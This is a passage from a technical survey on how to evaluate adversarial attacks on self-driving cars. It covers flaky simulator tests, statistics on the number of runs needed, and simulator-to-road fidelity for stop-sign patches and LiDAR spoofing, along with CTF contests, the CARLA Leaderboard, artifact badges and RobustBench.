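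| Physics | Fixed time step, in part | Large differences after collisions |
| Graphics hardware | None of the three | Small differences between images |
| Traffic spawning | Seeds, plus fixed vehicle models and starting positions | Faults in how the simulator sets up the scene |
| Message delays in the bridge | Synchronous running | Delays between the stack's own modules, if the simulator doesn't wait for them |
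| Random choices in the stack | Seeds | Changes in the order of calculations on graphics hardware |

### Measurements from 2021

Chance and colleagues measured CARLA 0.9.6 with the time step fixed at 0.05 seconds and synchronous mode switched on. Cars and pedestrians followed set paths around a T-junction, with no driving stack involved. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times and recorded how much each road user's position varied between runs. They allowed a variation of 1 centimetre, small enough to tell a collision from a near miss.

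Paths varied most after a car hit a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of up to 59 centimetres, and single runs could deviate from the mean by more than that. The maximum standard deviation was 31 centimetres when two cars collided and 3 to 7 centimetres in tests with cars but no collision. In tests with only pedestrians, it was less than a billionth of a millimetre. The tests with cars stayed within the tolerance only when the team kept processor load at 75 percent or less and ignored everything after a collision.

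A collision also affected road users who were not involved in it. In the pedestrian test, a second car's path began to vary between runs about five seconds after the collision. This complicates attack research, where a crash is often the outcome of interest. A platform can use the first crash in a run but should not rely heavily on a count of later ones.

Load could also bias a comparison. If an attack plugin uses the same graphics card as the simulator, it slows the machine only in the attacked runs, and some of the resulting change in driving might look like an effect of the attack. Running the plugin in the clean runs as well, and discarding its output, would avoid this. Chance and colleagues reduced the variation at 75 percent load by giving the simulator priority over other programs, but did not eliminate it.

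Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. A team that stopped after 100 runs would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of missing all three.

These results come from one computer and an old version of CARLA. They also describe paths, which can shift by several centimetres without changing whether the car passes the test.

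### How often the result changes

Amini and colleagues, at the University of Ottawa, tested whether the result itself changed between runs. They generated random driving tests for five combinations of simulator and driver, ran each test ten times, and counted a test as "hard flaky" if it passed in some runs and failed in others. They ran the simulators synchronously and controlled the seeds wherever the simulator allowed it. Each of the first four combinations had separate pass marks for staying in lane, avoiding other vehicles, avoiding fixed objects and reaching the destination, so each has a range of hard flaky rates.

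| Simulator and driver | Tests | Hard flaky tests, depending on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (a modular stack) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (an end-to-end stack) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road, lane-keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

The team also counted "soft flaky" tests, in which the score varied noticeably even if the verdict did not. The highest rate was 98 percent, for Transfuser's distance to its destination. None of those tests switched between pass and fail on that measure, so the 98 percent is a poor measure of how reliable the verdicts are.

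Amini and colleagues conclude that modular stacks are less flaky than end-to-end ones, perhaps because a separate controller smooths out errors. That is plausible, but they compared only one stack of each kind, and the difference comes from lane-keeping. For avoiding other vehicles, the modular stack, Pylot, had a slightly higher rate of flakiness than the end-to-end stack, Transfuser (6 percent against 4).

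Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see whether the odd runs were obvious glitches. In one, the streets disappeared, which justifies discarding the run. But in 28 of the 40, the runs differed only slightly and all looked like normal driving, so a platform can't clean up its results by deleting runs that look wrong. In one example from the paper, the car avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another.

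In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn of the University of Sheffield found a high rate of inconsistent results with a more recent driving stack, TransFuser++. They cut the routes of CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 into 128 scenarios, ran each ten times, and called a scenario flaky if the number of infractions of any type changed between runs. Forty scenarios, or 31.3 percent, were flaky. At one four-way stop, the car passed safely in some runs and got stuck or hit another car in others.

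In their flakiest scenario, the variation came from the collision sensor instead. A software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and the driving looked the same each time, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

A follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used CARLA 0.9.15 and 220 short routes from Bench2Drive, a public benchmark. It found that 96 routes, or 43.6 percent, were flaky. The rate was higher than in the earlier study, but the routes were different and the team counted more types of infraction, so the increase doesn't show that CARLA got worse. One of the new types, driving much slower than the surrounding traffic, varied more than any other.

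The number of stop-sign violations did not vary in the 96 flaky scenarios, while the number of collisions with vehicles varied a great deal. This is encouraging for stop-sign benchmarks, but these tests did not include attacks on the signs. If an attack made the car stop just short of the line or just past it, small differences between runs could change whether a violation is recorded.

The follow-up also traced when runs first diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the sensor data already differed within the first three simulation steps, or 0.15 seconds. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. This seems right, and it gives developers a specific place to look. However, because these runs differed almost from the start, it's unclear whether they would have diverged later anyway, so repairing the set-up may expose other causes.

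The paper's similarity score for two CARLA runs fell below 10 percent after 12 seconds, which makes the runs look more different than they were. The score is the product of about 480 separate comparisons, and on average each pair of sensor readings or commands was still about 99.5 percent alike.

MetaDrive was far more repeatable, with no flaky scenarios out of 200 in the first study and three out of 1,000 in the second. But its test driver used simple LiDAR readings and no camera images, so these results don't show that MetaDrive would be equally repeatable in a test of adversarial patches.

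### What researchers can do about flaky tests

Throwing flaky tests away is the simplest response, but a poor one for an attack benchmark. Flaky scenarios are often close calls, in which a small disturbance decides whether the car crashes, so they may be the ones in which a weak attack would succeed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of tests were flaky and that the team discarded them when building its dataset.

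Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes a run, this takes about 25 hours. Amini and colleagues tried to reduce reruns by training classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers worked fairly well, but each works for only one pair of simulator and stack and was trained on ten runs of each of 1,000 tests. They would therefore save few runs on a platform that often adds new stacks.

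Researchers can also run the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that a result is probably more reliable if two simulators agree on it than if they disagree. However, agreement between single runs is weak evidence. If an attack succeeded half the time in each simulator, two single runs would agree half the time by chance. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since the simulators may model the road or the camera differently. The comparison is more useful once researchers have repeated the test in each simulator and know how much its results vary.

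Delta debugging helps explain a failure once researchers have found it. The method removes part of a test, runs what is left, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. With flaky tests, one run can't show whether the removed part mattered. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, therefore repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically. To save time, they do the full set of repeats only when necessary.

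Valle and colleagues tested a method for shortening failing tests on software that assigns elevators to passengers and on a small mobile robot, but not on cars. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. On a driving platform, the method could reduce a long route to the few seconds that lead to a crash. Researchers shouldn't use the shortened route to score the attack, though, because it was selected for its tendency to produce failures.

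### How many runs are enough?

Repeated runs are still necessary with any of these remedies. The calculations below use standard formulas and are not results from the studies. They assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

Three successes in three runs sound conclusive, as in the Carnegie Mellon test where a patch stopped the TCP agent every time. But if the true success rate were 29 percent, three successes in a row would still happen with probability

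0.29³ ≈ 0.025

so the lower end of a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval is about 29 percent. Eight successes in ten runs give an interval of 44 to 97 percent. With 80 in 100, it narrows to 71 to 87 percent.

It takes even more runs to show that an attack rarely works. If its true success rate is 5 percent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. A team therefore needs 59 failures in a row to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent.

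Comparing two attacks is harder still. The number of runs needed for each attack is about

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For rates of 60 and 70 percent, n is about 356. That makes 712 runs in total, or roughly 59 hours at five minutes each. A ranking based on ten runs per attack can separate a very strong attack from a useless one, but not 60 percent from 70.

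If the simulator is perfectly repeatable and all the seeds stay the same, every run is a copy of the first, so fifty-nine failures provide no more evidence than one. Researchers can change the seeds to vary the traffic or the noise, but they need to say which seeds they changed, because the success rate applies only to that kind of variation.

### More runs or more scenarios?

Repeating one scenario shows how reliably an attack works there, but not how well it would work at other intersections. If a patch always works at half of a city's intersections and never at the rest, 1,000 runs at one intersection will give a success rate of either 100 percent or zero, even though the average across the city is 50 percent.

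With m randomly chosen scenarios and r runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

B/m + W/(m · r)

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 60 percent and the rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.20, and a team that can afford 300 runs has these choices:

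| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20.2 percentage points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.5 percentage points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.8 percentage points |

The last option gives the best average, but it can't show which scenarios are flaky. Thirty scenarios with ten runs each is a reasonable compromise, especially if someone has to build each scenario by hand. With that design, each attack would need about 890 runs under the same assumptions, instead of the 356 calculated above. Testing both attacks in the same scenarios should reduce that number, since a difficult intersection usually lowers both success rates.

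The scenarios also have to represent the conditions the claim covers. The PASS stop-sign tests, for example, all used the same kind of straight road, so their results can't support a claim about intersections in general.

A platform should publish the number of scenarios, how its team chose them, and the result of every run, with and without the attack, including runs in which the simulator crashed. To calculate a confidence interval, the team can repeatedly draw whole scenarios at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each, and measure how much the average varies across draws. Treating 300 runs from 30 scenarios as 300 independent tests would make the interval too narrow.

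The record of each run should include the time step, synchronisation setting and hardware, as well as the seeds and software versions. Chance and colleagues also recommend logging the processor load and every road user's position at fixed intervals. A second team that gets a different result can then use the log to find when the two runs diverged.

Publishing every run also prevents a team from reporting only its best one. An attack that works 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. When Amini and colleagues searched for tests in which Pylot came too close to other vehicles, they found 19 by running each test once, and 66 by running each test ten times and keeping the worst result.

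## Do simulator results carry over to real vehicles?

Repeating a simulated test makes the result more precise, but it may still not hold on real roads. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real world in what a given test measures. The PASS developers checked their simulation's fidelity with one attack, the ShapeShifter stop sign.

### The PASS fidelity test

Shen and colleagues printed the altered sign, fixed it over a portable stop sign and reserved a dead-end road for the test. The car approached from 300 feet (91 metres) at 10 mph while an iPhone 11 on the windscreen filmed the sign. The team recorded 20 of these drives, and one drive in the simulator on a road of similar shape. According to the PASS project page, the sign in the real drives was either in the middle or at the end of the road. The team ran the detector on every frame and compared its confidence in the simulated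 drive with its confidence in each real one.

The comparison used Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The 20 correlations averaged 0.75, ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, and were all statistically significant. By a common convention, an r above 0.5 is strong. The team concluded that the simulator was realistic enough for their security evaluation, at least for this type of attack.

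The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because adding a constant c to one series doesn't change the correlation:

r(x + c, y) = r(x, y)

Suppose the detector's confidence in four simulated frames is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and in the matching real frames it is 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The correlation between the two sets is 1. But at the 0.3 detection threshold that PASS used for ShapeShifter, the detector misses the sign in every simulated frame and finds it in every real one. If this continued for long enough, the simulated car would run the stop sign and the real car would stop.

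Distance alone can also produce a high correlation. Suppose the sign is too far away to detect in the first half of both drives, so the confidence there is zero. In the second half, confidence averages 0.4 in each drive with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the two series are completely unrelated. Over the whole drive,

r = (0.5 · 0.4² − 0.2²) / (0.5 · (0.4² + 0.2²) − 0.2²) ≈ 0.67

which is within the range the PASS team measured, even though this simulator would predict nothing about individual frames once the sign was close enough to detect. Filming an ordinary stop sign on the same road would help to show how much of the 0.75 comes from distance.

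The significance tests don't settle the matter either, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A drive of 300 feet at 10 mph gives about 409 frames at 20 frames a second. If each series has a correlation of 0.95 between one frame and the next, a standard correction reduces these to the equivalent of about 21 independent frames. The 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.75 then widens from 0.70–0.79 to 0.47–0.89. The 20 correlations also aren't independent of each other, since they all use the same simulated drive. The team recorded only one simulated drive because it considered simulation results "generally quite stable".

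The team also compared the simulator's results with ShapeShifter's published physical results, and the two differed at only one of 15 positions. This is more convincing than the correlation because it compares actual detections, so a constant offset couldn't hide a disagreement. But both checks are component-level. The detector processed the filmed drives afterwards and had no control over the car, so the test can't show whether a real car would have stopped when the simulated one did.

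Testing one attack also can't show that the simulator is accurate for others. A printed sign mainly tests how well the simulator renders a flat surface in changing light, so it provides little evidence about its modeling of laser pulses or GPS signals. The team stays within this limit when it reports the test, but elsewhere in the paper it cites the same results as evidence about "today's representative AD AI attacks" in general.

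A better fidelity test would compare outcomes. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one and recorded whether the safety result was the same in both. They treat a failure that appears only in the detailed simulator as the more serious disagreement, since a team using only the simple one would miss it. Their study involved no attacks or real cars, but a platform could count disagreements between its simulator and a test track in the same way.

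### Why PASS is mainly a simulator

Shen and colleagues rate simulation above real vehicles on everything except fidelity. Simulation costs less, a successful attack injures no one, and researchers can change the weather or the road by editing a file. Simulated runs are also faster and easier to repeat, although flaky tests make them less repeatable than they seem.

They therefore made PASS mainly a simulator. Its real vehicles are for improving the simulation, for example by calibrating the sensor models, and for occasional road tests that are easy to set up safely. Besides the fidelity test, they give two reasons for accepting the loss of realism. Simulators are improving because the whole industry needs them, and a practical attack or defence should be able to cope with a change of environment anyway.

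The choice is sensible, but the last reason for it applies only to defences, which need to work in many environments. An attack that fails in the simulator may still be dangerous on a particular road, because an attacker needs only one environment where it works.

### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Early tests on real cars suggested that sign attacks would carry over. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. The developers of FTE, one of the stop-sign attacks that the SysAdv team later rebuilt, also reported success against a commercial car, whose model they didn't name.

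Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The team rebuilt the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks and computed a version of each on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then tested whether the patches would transfer, as black-box attacks, to the cars' own models.

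The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, with three runs of each. Only two worked. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid the speed-limit sign from it. FTE failed on every car.

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between models in the original papers. But the two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly counted camera frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted runs in which the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Three runs per combination are too few to judge any one combination, but 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these attacks generally don't work on production cars.

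The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every vehicle sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

The cars also kept signs in memory for much longer than researchers had assumed. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed its position. Object trackers typically drop a hidden object after less than three seconds.

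With such a memory, a patch that hides a sign has to work every time the car could detect it. If there are k independent chances and the patch works each time with probability p, the sign stays hidden with probability

p^k

so a patch that works 90 percent of the time succeeds overall only 35 percent of the time when k is 10. A fake sign needs to work only once, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At just 10 percent per chance, it succeeds 65 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues built this effect into a new success metric and recalculated results for existing attacks. Some that had scored roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

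However, memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The car without a long memory withstood all 18 attacked runs, and the only car that any attack fooled had a long memory. Differences between the detectors are probably at least as important.

ShapeShifter's success in PASS at 10 mph depended on the tracker dropping the sign, so a stack with the longer memory would probably have stopped at that speed too. A simulator can therefore overstate an attack's effect, even if it renders the sign perfectly, because its driving stack is unlike the software in production cars.

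The team tested only the display and didn't measure whether a car braked. They drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park they used. A sign on a rooftop is also unlikely to be on any map, so a car that checks its camera against a map would have lost that protection.

### LiDAR attacks on current sensors

LiDAR attacks depend even more on the hardware. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and measured point injection on seven of them. The PASS team's two vehicles carry three of those seven.

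| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points | Could the attacker choose the pattern? | PASS vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | One pulse at a time, predictable timing | 6,523 | Yes | Chassis |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 9,711 | No | Lincoln |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No | Chassis |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No | – |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No | – |
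| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No | – |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse signature | 113 | No | – |

An attack that placed a phantom car in front of the chassis through its VLP-16 would therefore not work in the same way on the Lincoln, or even through another sensor on the chassis. It would not be enough to describe such an attack as "tested on a real PASS vehicle".

The measurements also contradicted an earlier finding that sunlight weakens LiDAR attacks. The earlier team had injected about 4,000 false points indoors but fewer than 1,800 outdoors. With better optics, Sato and colleagues injected slightly more points outdoors than indoors at 10 metres (6,514 against 6,131). They suspect that the earlier team's laser beam had spread too much. A platform that had built the earlier result into its sensor model would have understated how well LiDAR attacks work in daylight.

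The same group later moved its tests to a private road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting the attack from about 110 metres away. They tested a Livox Horizon and a Hesai AT128, each with its own detector, and made four drives at each speed. The table compares their 60 km/h results with how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. This comparison assumes that a successful attack means a missed detection.

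| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack clearly worked on the Horizon. On the AT128 it worked at longer distances, but between 20 and 30 metres it had no measurable effect, because the detector did no better in clean runs. The team attributes the fall to 50 percent in that range to gaps in its equipment's reception of the LiDAR's signal, which may be true.

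The results also showed that pulse signatures protect LiDARs less than earlier measurements suggested. The group's earlier attack had removed at most about 20 percent of the points on two LiDARs with pulse signatures, the AT128 and the XT32. The new adaptive attack, which used knowledge of the sensor's scan timing, removed at least 96 percent within a limited angle. A platform that still used the older measurements would treat those sensors as much safer than they are.

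In the fast drives, a person drove the car. For a closed-loop test, the team used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware with a VLP-32c lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car. With the attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and hit it. The team ran this test at night and limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued. According to the team's project page, people who might be exposed to the laser wore protective goggles.

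The team therefore ran the high-speed test without a driving stack in control and used a stack only at low speed. The team reasonably argues that a high-speed crash is very likely possible, but nobody has shown one in a test that combines high speed with a driving stack. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, extends the work to detecting such attacks, but it isn't an independent check because the same nine researchers wrote it.

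### Mixing real cars with virtual traffic

In mixed testing, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer simulates some of the other road users, so the car can drive faster without a real collision. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at Tongji University in Shanghai with 14 automated cars, simulated traffic and a driverless target vehicle with a foam body. Its "adversarial" tests involve aggressive traffic rather than attacks on sensors, but the equipment could be used for both.

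The main advantage is that the brakes, tyres and steering are real, so the car reacts with its true delays, which a simulator may model badly. A mistake leads only to a collision with a virtual car. MetAdv's vehicle-in-the-loop tests should have the same advantage.

Virtual objects are less useful for testing perception. VP-AutoTest sends the positions of virtual vehicles to the car as data, so the camera and LiDAR never sense them. A patch on a virtual truck would have no effect, and a LiDAR attack would have no reflections to remove. To test those attacks, researchers would need to use a real object as the target, such as the foam vehicle, and keep only the surrounding traffic virtual. Otherwise they would have to insert simulated sensor data, which would raise the same doubts about fidelity.

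Delays also matter, because a virtual car that appears 3 metres from where it should be could cause a collision without any attack. The basic clock synchronisation in VP-AutoTest is accurate to 10 milliseconds, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels 17 centimetres. Messages from its roadside units can take up to 200 milliseconds, or 3.3 metres at that speed. A mixed platform should log these delays.

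Cui and colleagues also compare mixed tests with real ones to estimate how credible each scenario is, and use more physical components where credibility is low. This is a good rule for attack platforms too, but it is hardest to apply to high-speed crashes because the real tests needed for comparison are too dangerous to run.

### What to record in a road test

To repeat a road test, a second team needs a record of the physical conditions as well as the code. Published studies already report some of these conditions. Wang and colleagues, for example, give the time of day, the light level (25,000 to 30,000 lux), the speed and the approximate starting distance. The other items in the list below are proposals.

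| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Print | Final image file, printer, ink, material, gloss, size, and colours measured after printing |
| Placement | Height, angle and distance from the lane, with photographs |
| Light | Lux at the sign and at the camera, direction of the sun, weather |
| Camera | Model, lens, position, resolution, frame rate and exposure settings |
| LiDAR | Exact model, hardware revision, firmware version and settings |
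| Vehicle | Model year, software version, map version and driver-assistance settings |
| Surroundings | Buildings, parked cars and other signs in view |
| Runs | Speed, order, resets, clean runs and every failed attempt |

The printed colours matter because two printers can produce differently coloured signs from the same image file, even though RP2 penalises colours that printers can't reproduce.

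Units need checking as well. Sato and colleagues' table of LiDAR results labels the outdoor tests "Daytime: 70 lux", which is closer to the light in a dim room than to daylight. They may have meant 70,000 lux, but a team trying to match the conditions would have to ask them.

Whether a LiDAR attack works can depend on the surroundings. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report that earlier attacks on the software that works out a vehicle's position from LiDAR data often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many distinctive shapes to match. They designed their own attack to overcome this. A result from an empty car park may therefore not hold on a street.

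The order of the runs matters because a detected sign stays in the car's memory for a long time. If a car detects an ordinary sign and the driver turns back before passing it, the sign may still be in memory during the next run, and a working patch would appear to fail. Researchers should drive past the sign or reset the system between runs, and record which they did.

A firmware update could change the timing or signature of a LiDAR's pulses without changing the sensor's appearance, so it is easy to overlook. Protections that rely on pulse timing and signatures are still developing. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that picks new random parameters for every shot, because adaptive attacks still work against signatures based on timing alone. If a manufacturer sold old and new versions under the same product name,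 two teams could follow the same record and get opposite results.

Under an agreement with the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues listed five car models without revealing which four they had tested or which results belonged to which car. Another team could buy all five and still not know which one had missed the stop sign or which software version it was running. A platform could keep the identities and versions in a sealed record and let an independent laboratory repeat the test under the same agreement.

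## Who may contribute, and who checks the results?

Researchers who design an attack are usually the first to test it, and often nobody repeats the test. A shared platform can involve other people in several ways. Its developers can invite collaborators, as the PASS team does, or maintainers can review changes to public code, as they do for the CARLA simulator. Organisers can run other people's entries on a hosted leaderboard or in a timed competition. Conference reviewers can check the artifacts behind a paper.

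| Model | Who submits | Who runs the test | What they check | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited collaborators (PASS) | Groups that the developers admit | Developers and collaborators | No published rules | Depends on the developers |
| Public code (CARLA simulator) | Anyone | Contributors and maintainers | The change to the code | Anyone can propose a fix |
| Hosted leaderboard (CARLA Leaderboard) | Teams that the organisers approve | Organisers | Driving on secret routes | Organisers issue a new version |
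| Timed competition (AutoDriving CTF) | Players | Organisers | Whether the car crashes or breaks a traffic rule | Mostly in the next contest |
| Artifact review (ACM badges) | Authors of a paper | Reviewers, with the authors' artifacts | Whether the artifacts work and give the published results | Authors correct the paper |

Reviewing code differs from reviewing an experiment, so a maintainer can accept an attack plugin that runs without errors but overstates what an attacker could do. In leaderboards, competitions and artifact review, someone other than the entrant runs the test, which makes it harder for entrants to report only their good results.

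### The AutoDriving CTF

CTF stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which teams score points by solving security challenges. Murray (2020), in *ASGuard Wins Baidu AutoDriving CTS Competition*, reports that Baidu Security hosted the first AutoDriving CTF in September 2020 and that 24 teams competed for 24 hours. The second was held in 2021 at DEF CON 29, a hacker conference. Hu and colleagues count more than 100 teams across both contests, which would mean at least 77 in 2021, while Shen and colleagues count more than 100 in 2021 alone.

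*AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*, posted by The Dark Tangent, describes the organisers' plan for the second contest. Players would send in an image, a program or an answer, and the organisers would run the entries themselves for most challenges. In the simulator challenges, a player had to make the car crash or break a traffic rule to score. The 2020 contest had also judged the car's behaviour. Only a few patches caused a collision, and the truck patch that fooled the detector more than 60 percent of the time still failed the challenge.

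The organisers also planned to limit what attackers could do. False GPS positions would have to stay within a set distance of the car's true position, and a player who controlled another vehicle would not be allowed to simply drive it into the tested car. The PASS papers describe no such limits for the platform.

The difficulty of a challenge could change from year to year. Hu and colleagues describe a truck challenge with both a detector and a tracker, but the 2021 plan mentions only a detector. In 2024, DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF* page announced new difficulty levels for some traffic challenges that included object tracking. Teams that "made the truck invisible" in different years may therefore have beaten quite different systems.

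Two of the five winning teams in 2021 asked for an online service because of the hardware PASS needed, such as graphics processors. The need was probably greater among the teams the organisers didn't ask, since teams without the hardware were less likely to win.

The 2021 plan also mentions only one video per truck submission and no repeated runs, so a team could score with one lucky crash. The annual CARLA Challenge, a timed competition without attacks, has a better rule that requires each team to complete 10 routes in two weather conditions with five repetitions, or 100 drives in all.

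### Submitting an agent to the CARLA Leaderboard

To enter the Leaderboard, a team registers on EvalAI, states its members' affiliations and waits for the organisers' approval. Under CARLA's current guide, the team then packages its agent as a Docker image, a file that contains the program and the software it needs. The team uploads the image to the qualifier for the SENSORS or MAP track and, if the agent passes, to the main track. The organisers may close tracks during the annual competition.

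Under CARLA's terms, the organisers remove team members who have no valid affiliation. The rule makes it harder for one group to enter under several names, but it could exclude researchers who work alone.

Teams decide whether to publish a result, and they can restart a submission, which creates a new one with the same image. A team can therefore run an unchanged agent several times and publish only its best score. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of 20 is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the agent's true mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a gain of about 3.7 points with no improvement in driving. The organisers could remove most of this advantage by publishing the average of all runs of the same image.

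The secret routes have a similar weakness, because each submission returns the agent's performance on every route. A team can currently submit 20 times a month, so it can get up to 240 of these reports a year and learn which changes help on the secret routes without seeing them. CARLA also kept the same test routes when it moved from version 2.0 to 2.1.

An attack leaderboard would need stricter rules, since every report would help an attacker adjust a patch. One solution is to give detailed results on a practice set and only an overall score on the secret set, then publish the secret scenarios when a new set replaces them so that outsiders could check whether they were fair.

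### What a conference badge certifies

Artifact review usually happens once, around the time a paper is published. Under ACM's scheme, the "Artifacts Available" badge certifies that the artifacts are in a public archive, but not that they work. "Artifacts Evaluated" means that reviewers found them at least functional. Only the badges for reproduced and replicated results certify that other people obtained the main results.

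Much driving-security research appears at NDSS, USENIX Security and VehicleSec, which ACM does not run. The meaning of a badge from one of these venues depends on that venue's rules for that year, and similarly worded badges can stand for different checks.

Reviewers can only check what authors provide. Shen and colleagues found public code for seven of the 34 security-conference papers they surveyed, so reviewers had little to run for most of them.

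A reviewer can carefully rerun an experiment and still miss its poor design. In the SysAdv study, the average success rate of the RP2 stop-sign attack was misleading because it included distances at which the detector often misses even an unaltered sign. A reviewer who reran the code would presumably get the same average and could fairly call the result reproduced. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to ask for a comparison that the authors hadn't made. A driving platform should require clean runs anyway, and these would give artifact reviewers that comparison.

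### How RobustBench handles stronger attacks

Image-classification researchers had a similar problem some years earlier. Despite thousands of papers on adversarial attacks, many defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses a standard test and is open to anyone who can find a stronger one.

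In its best-known test, the attacker may change each colour value of a small photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so the maintainers estimate it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. The estimate is

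R = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

where N is the number of images and c(i, a) is 1 if the classifier still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, another attack can lower R but never raise it. An average over attacks would hide weaknesses. If two attacks each fool 30 percent of the images, and no image is fooled by both, the average accuracy is 70 percent but only 40 percent of images survive both.

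The maintainers run this test independently of the team that submits the classifier. Some published defences did very badly. An early version of the RobustBench table lists a robust accuracy of 0.28 percent for one from the ICCV 2019 conference and 0.26 percent for one from ICLR 2020.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack, including an adaptive one. If it lowers a classifier's accuracy, the maintainers add the new figure in a separate column for the best known result. AutoAttack also raises a flag when its estimate may be unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks themselves. Entrants can supply evidence against their own scores too. The developers of the classifier at the top of the 2020 paper's table had used an additional attack, which lowered its accuracy very slightly, from 66.58 to 66.56 percent.

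The standard test matters because a platform can't rely on volunteers alone to check results. An earlier site, RobustML, depended entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that these came in too rarely to give a full picture of the field.

RobustBench also has three entry restrictions. The maintainers exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero. Many attacks use gradients to work out how to change each pixel to do the most damage, so zero gradients can hide those changes without making a classifier much harder to fool. The maintainers also exclude classifiers that make random choices and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. They accept that these restrictions bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them once reliable standard tests exist for such designs. Croce and colleagues still list all three on the project's software page.

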